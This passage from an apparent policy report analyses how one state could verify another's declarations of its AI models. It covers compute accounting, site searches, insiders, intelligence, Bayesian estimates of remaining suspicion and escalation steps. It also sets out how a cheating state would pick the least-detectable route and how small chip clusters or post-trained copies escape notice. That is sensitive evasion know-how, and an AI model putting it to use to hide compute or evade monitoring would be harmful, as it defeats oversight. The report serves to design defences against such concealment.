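A deleted model is also harder to trace than a dismantled bomb. South Africa melted down its bombs, but the uranium still appeared in its inventory. Deleting a 200-gigabyte model takes seconds and leaves no physical residue. Investigators might still find electricity bills, computing logs, forgotten checkpoints, and later models trained on the deleted one's answers. A careful state could remove or alter most of this evidence, so investigators would have to rely mainly on the people who worked on the model.

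A hidden model is also more useful than hidden centrifuge parts, because it would run as soon as someone copied it onto enough chips. The parts buried in the Iraqi garden would have been only a starting point for years of construction. Finding a saved model after the declaration date might therefore matter just as much as finding it before, whereas old nuclear plans are much less urgent to find once the factories are gone.

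Training a frontier model from scratch takes tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies in the world can make. Chemical and biological weapons programmes don't need such chips, which makes them easier to hide in this respect. Procurement intelligence could therefore be more useful against a large AI project than it was against Biopreparat.

### Using intelligence without losing the source

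Better evidence may reveal more about its source. Suppose an engineer secretly tells the checking state about the defence ministry's model and its score of 88. If only ten people know that number, publishing it could get the engineer arrested or killed. If the number came from a hacked computer, publishing it would probably lead the ministry to find the intrusion and end it.

Satellite images are easier to share because they don't endanger anyone, although they may reveal how good the satellite is. The IAEA showed its board the images of North Korea in a closed session in 1993. Fischer thinks this set a useful precedent for giving the agency access to national intelligence. In 1991 governments had given the inspectors in Iraq "sanitized" versions of what they knew, according to Thorne, presumably to protect their sources.

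A similar arrangement for AI might give a neutral body the location of a suspected project but not the reason for suspecting it. The body could add the location to a batch of routine inspections, as it would after an insider's report. This works for a building full of chips, but for a small model on an isolated network, the tip might have to be so specific that the visit would expose the source.

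The checking state could instead raise the matter privately and invite a correction. It might say only that it doubts the cyberattack entry and that the 30-day period for correcting honest mistakes is still open. This would give the declaring government a chance to find a model it didn't know about. If the government had hidden the model, it might quietly add it to the declaration, or move it and start looking for the informant.

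Other countries would have little reason to accept an accusation based on secret evidence, especially after Iraq in 2003. To win their support for penalties, the checking state will usually need evidence they can examine themselves, such as an inspection result or a refusal to allow an inspection. It doesn't need their agreement to protect itself. Its officials can quietly strengthen the power grid against an attacker whose model scores 88 while still treating the declared 80 as the official figure.

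## Weighing the evidence and deciding how much confidence it supports

By now the checking state may have a compute account that balances, satellite images that show nothing suspicious, interviews in which no engineer mentioned a missing model, and spies with nothing to report. These findings don't settle whether the list of declared models is complete, so analysts have to combine them into a judgement. Nobody has measured how often these checks would catch a real government hiding a model, so the probabilities in the examples are illustrative.

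### What three clean results are worth

Suppose analysts start out thinking there is a 20% chance that their rival has an undeclared stronger model. They carry out three checks with detection probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, and all three find nothing. Bayes' rule gives the suspicion that should remain:

remaining suspicion = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the starting suspicion, m is the chance that a state hiding a model would get these results, and h is the chance that an honest state would.

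If the checks are independent and never raise false alarms, a state hiding a more capable model passes all three 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), and an honest state always passes. If the initial probability of hiding was 20%, passing all three lowers it to 0.03 ÷ 0.83, or about 4%.

That figure is too reassuring if the checks tend to miss the same violations. A ten-person project using a few dozen chips might escape the power meters, the satellites and the interviews because it is small. In the worst case, all three checks would miss the same half of violations. A state that was hiding something would then pass them all 50% of the time, and suspicion would fall only to about 11%.

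Analysts can sometimes do better than 4%, because evading one check may expose a project to another. For example, contractors who work on an underground site may talk about it.

Real checks also raise false alarms. If each of the three checks has a 10% chance of flagging an honest state, about 27% of honest states will set off at least one alarm in any given round. Suppose the check with a 40% detection probability raises an alarm and the other two find nothing. A hiding state is four times as likely as an honest one to set off that alarm, but the two clean results count in the state's favour. The probability that the state is hiding a more capable model ends up at 24%, close to where it started, so the alarm justifies more questions but not an accusation.

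Repeating a check helps only if each round could catch what the previous one missed. If a check has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, four independent rounds have a 59% chance of detecting it. But four satellite passes over a building that looks like a warehouse may reveal no more than one pass would.

### A cheat picks the route least likely to fail

The calculation so far doesn't account for the fact that a government deliberately hiding a model will study the checks first. Baker and colleagues argue that a cheat who wants to avoid detection will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole regime is only about as good as its weakest check.

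Suppose there are three ways to hide a model, and the checks catch them 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. A state that chose among them at random would escape detection 43% of the time, and clean results would lower the estimated probability of a hidden model from 20% to about 10%. A state that chose the method least likely to be caught would escape 80% of the time, so clean results would lower that probability only to about 17%.

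Improving a check that is already strong would not help. If inspectors raised the 90% to 99%, the remaining suspicion would still be 17%, whereas raising the 20% to 60% would reduce it to 9%.

The more a state distrusted its rival to begin with, the better its weakest check needs to be. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in compliance as a level that a checking state might accept. To reach it, a state that starts with 20% suspicion would have to catch at least 56% of attempts on the weakest route, and one that starts with 50% suspicion would have to catch at least 89%. Two governments that agree on all the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether it is enough.

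Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest-link argument is an approximation. The route that is hardest to detect may also be very expensive, and a state might accept more risk to save money. A state could also combine small violations, taking some compute from declared data centres and some from a hidden site, so that neither looks serious. They suggest setting a lower threshold for each check, such as half the amount that would matter overall. In the earlier biology example, where 7,900 chips running for 90 days would matter, inspectors would look for about 3,950 chips in each place.

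The argument also applies only to deliberate concealment. A government that has never heard of a start-up did not choose where the start-up trained its model. Checks that a cheating state would avoid can still find honest omissions, so they are worth keeping.

### Which checks cover which omissions

The table judges how well each kind of check covers the omissions that a declaring state is most likely to make.

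| Omission | Compute accounting | Site search | Insiders | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased company model | Good, if the company used declared chips | None | Good, if many staff use the model | Some |
| Classified model | None, if the state excludes military chips | Only for very large projects | Weak, because few people know and the penalties are severe | Some |
| Hidden cluster | None | Good for large sites that nobody has disguised, weak for others | Some, from builders and suppliers | Some, from orders and intercepted messages |
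| Post-trained copy of a declared model | None, if the job was small | None | Weak, because few people know | Weak until somebody uses the model |
| Developer unknown to the state | Some, from cloud companies' records | Only if it has a large site of its own | Weak, because nobody knows to invite its staff | Weak |

Intelligence gathering is the only check with much chance of finding a small classified project. Computing records offer the only reasonable hope of finding a developer that the government has overlooked, because they might show a cloud tenant that nobody has questioned. Two checks cover a post-trained copy, but both depend largely on the same few people, so they would tend to fail together.

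The entries in the site-search column depend heavily on the size of the data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how small a data centre can get before outsiders stop noticing it. By their figures, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, so its cooling equipment looks odd for a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

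Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of 10,000 chips comes from one test, in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. They conclude that a state trying to conceal a cluster might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. The 32,000 chips that could train a large frontier model in 90 days fall within that range.

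Analysts can use this kind of table with Bayes' rule by dividing their initial probability that the rival left something out among the possible omissions. The next example assumes that the rival made at most one omission.

| Omission | Starting suspicion | Chance that the checks would find it | Suspicion after clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased company model | 5% | 80% | 1.1% |
| Classified model | 6% | 20% | 5.2% |
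| Hidden cluster | 2% | 60% | 0.9% |
| Post-trained copy | 5% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Unknown developer | 2% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Total | 20% | | 12.9% |

About three-quarters of the remaining suspicion concerns classified models and post-trained copies. Reporting only a single figure of 13% would hide this from the officials who most need to know it. Those who protect the power grid should worry about these two omissions in particular, because undeclared models of these kinds are the most likely to lead in cyberattack. Those who prepare for engineered pathogens might reasonably worry less.

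### Three packages of checks

The checking state's options depend on how much access its rival grants and how mature the technology is. The packages below build on the grouping already applied to hidden sites, which comes from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

| Package | What it includes | When a state could use it | How intrusive it is | What it would add |
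|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Satellites, trade records and spies | Now | No visits, but the rival may object to the spying | Signs of large hidden clusters and a few secret projects |
| Inspections | Chip counts, cameras, interviews, and checks of computing logs | As soon as both states agree | Very: foreign officials enter data centres and question staff | Good coverage of companies' unreleased models |
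| New hardware | Devices attached to chips, mutually secured computers, and more secure chips | Two years or more | Fewer people see secrets, but foreign equipment sits beside the host's chips | Much better evidence of what declared chips have done |

Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that methods requiring no access are of limited use for checking computations. A state that has only these methods should hardly change its view if they find nothing suspicious, except about very large projects.

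Inspections could improve verification quickly. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, they don't have to wait for chips that report their own location.

Rivals have accepted regular inspections before. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States carried out 16 and Russia 17 in the treaty's first 11 months, and the two sides exchanged over 1,700 notifications. Eighteen visits a year could cover a country's largest AI sites, but not the hundreds of smaller ones where a state might hide a few thousand chips.

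The two states could instead station inspectors permanently at the largest sites. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the US government, but each state would find its rival's inspectors much harder to accept.

New hardware would take longer, but Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one useful device in under two years. The device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Operators could add it to existing chips, though fitting it to millions of them would take more time.

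Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years. This suggests that classified systems will remain a gap in verification even after checks on companies have become quite good.

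The hardware package is also the only one with much chance of detecting small jobs on declared chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chips, or taps on the network between them, might even show that a frontier model has never left approved chips and that inspectors know about all its uses. This could greatly improve coverage of post-trained copies. It would not help against the hypothetical defence ministry, which could download its foreign open-weight model onto any chips.

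The two states should probably start with inspections of companies and pay for hardware research at the same time. If they waited for the hardware, they would have only satellites and spies for several years while models improved. But inspections alone would barely cover small post-training projects, and the work needed to fix that takes a long time.

### How much verification is enough?

The Congressional Research Service divides verification into five parts: wording the treaty, monitoring, analysing the data, evaluating what it means, and resolving any problem. Analysts can estimate how much suspicion remains, but evaluation is mainly political, because leaders have to decide how much suspicion they will accept. The Service concludes that verification is "almost always a matter of judgment".

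The most demanding standard is certainty that no violation exists, which no regime could meet. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on arms control verification treats total certainty as unobtainable and instead raises the question of what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

The United States has used a more practical standard, considering a treaty effectively verifiable if the US could detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. Wasil and colleagues propose a similar standard for AI, which they call "early and reliable" warning. A state should be very likely to detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage.

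To apply this standard, the checking state has to know which violations would be significant. In the earlier example, a hidden system scoring 86 at cyberattack would make the claim false. But if the checking state's networks could already withstand a system scoring 90, the hidden system would do little extra harm. A state can get some idea of what its networks can withstand by attacking them with its own best models.

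Critics of arms control distrusted this kind of reasoning. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, published during the Cold War, rejected the assumption that Soviet violations had been too small to matter. One of its main examples was the SS-25 missile, which it considered a breach of SALT II. The Soviet Union said the missile was a permitted update of an older one, so better satellites could not have ended the dispute. The critics were right that a state can convince itself that any violation is insignificant, especially if it wants to keep the treaty.

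Krass observes in his preface that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Someone who opposes exchanging declarations with China could demand a level of proof that no declaration could meet, and someone who favours it could dismiss every gap. Governments could make both tactics harder by deciding, before they see any results, what they would regard as significant.

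The requirement to detect a violation "in time" is particularly hard to meet for AI. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days, and the checking state needs 60 days to strengthen its defences. To be ready when the run ends, the state must discover it within the first 30 days. If a check has a 50% chance of exposing the run over the full 90 days, and the daily risk of exposure is constant, it has only about a 21% chance of exposing the run in the first 30.

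The checking state is unlikely to get any useful warning of a fine-tuning job that takes two or three weeks. It would therefore always have to keep its defences strong enough for a system somewhat better than the declared best. By the American standard, then, a declaration might be verifiable for large training runs but not for small ones.

### What to do about an ambiguous result

Most findings that raise concern will be ambiguous, such as a few million unexplained chip-hours or an engineer's recollection of an unfamiliar model name. Mauricio Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), divides the search for undeclared nuclear facilities into finding grounds for suspicion and then resolving those suspicions. Spies and satellites may be good at finding grounds for suspicion, but resolving it usually requires the host state's cooperation.

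Baker and colleagues list responses that put increasing pressure on the declaring state, and the Congressional Research Service describes what a state can do if those fail. The steps for a capability declaration might be as follows.

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A standing commission of experts from both states discusses the finding in private. Baker and colleagues quote Krass's view that continuing consultation may be the most important form of cooperation between the parties.

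2. **Concentrate on the suspicious place.** Inspectors re-run more of the declared work, interview more staff or recount every chip at the site. The IAEA sometimes has a nuclear plant take its whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. That expense gives operators a good reason to keep accurate records in the first place.

3. **Ask for more access than usual.** A sealed computer might release more than a pass or fail. If that isn't enough, the host could let more of its own employees examine the records, and let foreign inspectors see the code only as a last resort.

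4. **Pause the suspect chips.** At $2 per chip-hour, a two-week pause would cost about $21 million for 32,000 chips and $1.1 billion for 1.7 million. The checking state should therefore ask to pause only the chips it has reason to suspect. A pause also can't stop work at a site that nobody has found.

5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The checking state might withhold some of the benefits it had promised. Otherwise, its rival could commit several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one, and pay nothing for any of them.

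6. **Respond outside the agreement.** If the problem continues, the checking state can impose sanctions or export controls, or strengthen its own forces to cancel out the advantage.

7. **Withdraw.** The checking state stops sharing its own declarations and assumes that its rival's are unreliable.

A state with strong evidence of a dangerous model would not have to take these steps in order. It can also start strengthening its defences while it is still asking questions, because it can do so without accusing anyone.

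The two states should use the milder measures often enough that a request doesn't seem like an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. A right to inspect suspicious data centres could also go unused, so the agreement might require a few inspections every year whether or not anyone is suspicious.

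It should also specify what a refusal means. In the earlier case, one alarm and two clean results left suspicion at 24%. Suppose a hiding state would refuse a follow-up inspection 80% of the time, and an honest state would refuse 20% of the time to protect its secrets. A refusal would then raise suspicion to 55%. If the agreement made refusal itself a breach, honest states would have a strong reason to let inspectors in. If they then refused only 5% of the time, while hiding states still refused 80%, a refusal would raise suspicion to 83%.

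The IAEA can report a state for non-compliance without proving what the state is hiding. A neutral AI body would need the same power. Otherwise, a government with a hidden model could avoid a finding against it indefinitely by keeping inspectors out.

### The risk of false confidence

One could accept all these procedures and still think that a partial regime does more harm than good. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, searching for hidden sites will become impractical sooner than tracking chips or monitoring declared ones. Inspectors would then see only the compute that states choose to show. They also found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones.

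A hidden project could do much of its early research without any realistic risk of detection. Scher cites research which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, but testing whether an idea works in a frontier model takes far more chips.

A rival's declaration can leave a state worse off if its leaders treat the checks as more thorough than they were. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if a hidden model caught it unprepared, and could prevent the loss by spending 10. It should prepare whenever it puts the chance of a hidden model above 10%. Without a declaration, it puts the chance at 20%, so it prepares. With a declaration, three clean results persuade its leaders that the chance has fallen to 4%, so they stop preparing. If the rival chose the weakest route, they should still put the chance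 at 17%, and the state's expected loss is about 17 units instead of the 10 it would have spent on preparing.

In the same example, leaders who interpret a partial regime properly would keep preparing at 17% suspicion and lose only the cost of the checks. If better checks really reduced suspicion to 4%, they could stop preparing, and their expected loss would fall from 10 units to about 4. In the meantime, they would have learned which models their rival admits to and might have found some honest omissions.

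False confidence therefore depends on people as much as on the checks. Leaders who have just signed an agreement will want to tell the public that it works, and a fall in suspicion from 20% to 17% is hard to present as a success. Analysts could resist this pressure by reporting the remaining suspicion separately for each kind of omission, as in the earlier table, and by stating which checks they have never tested against a real attempt at deception.

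A government could also measure how good the checks are. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team looks for ways to evade verification and another tries to stop it. A government could run such an exercise on its own territory by having a small team secretly post-train a model on 68 chips while its analysts try to find the project. If the analysts found three out of ten such projects, the best estimate of the detection probability would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. If checks on another state then found nothing, a 20% suspicion that it was hiding a more capable model would fall to between 8% and 19%. Even that wide range would be more useful to leaders than an untested claim that the checks are strong.

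The objection is most persuasive for cyberattack. A government that would relax its cyber defences after a clean report would be better off without the report. For large training runs, a clean report backed by a reliable chip register could justify a substantial change in plans.
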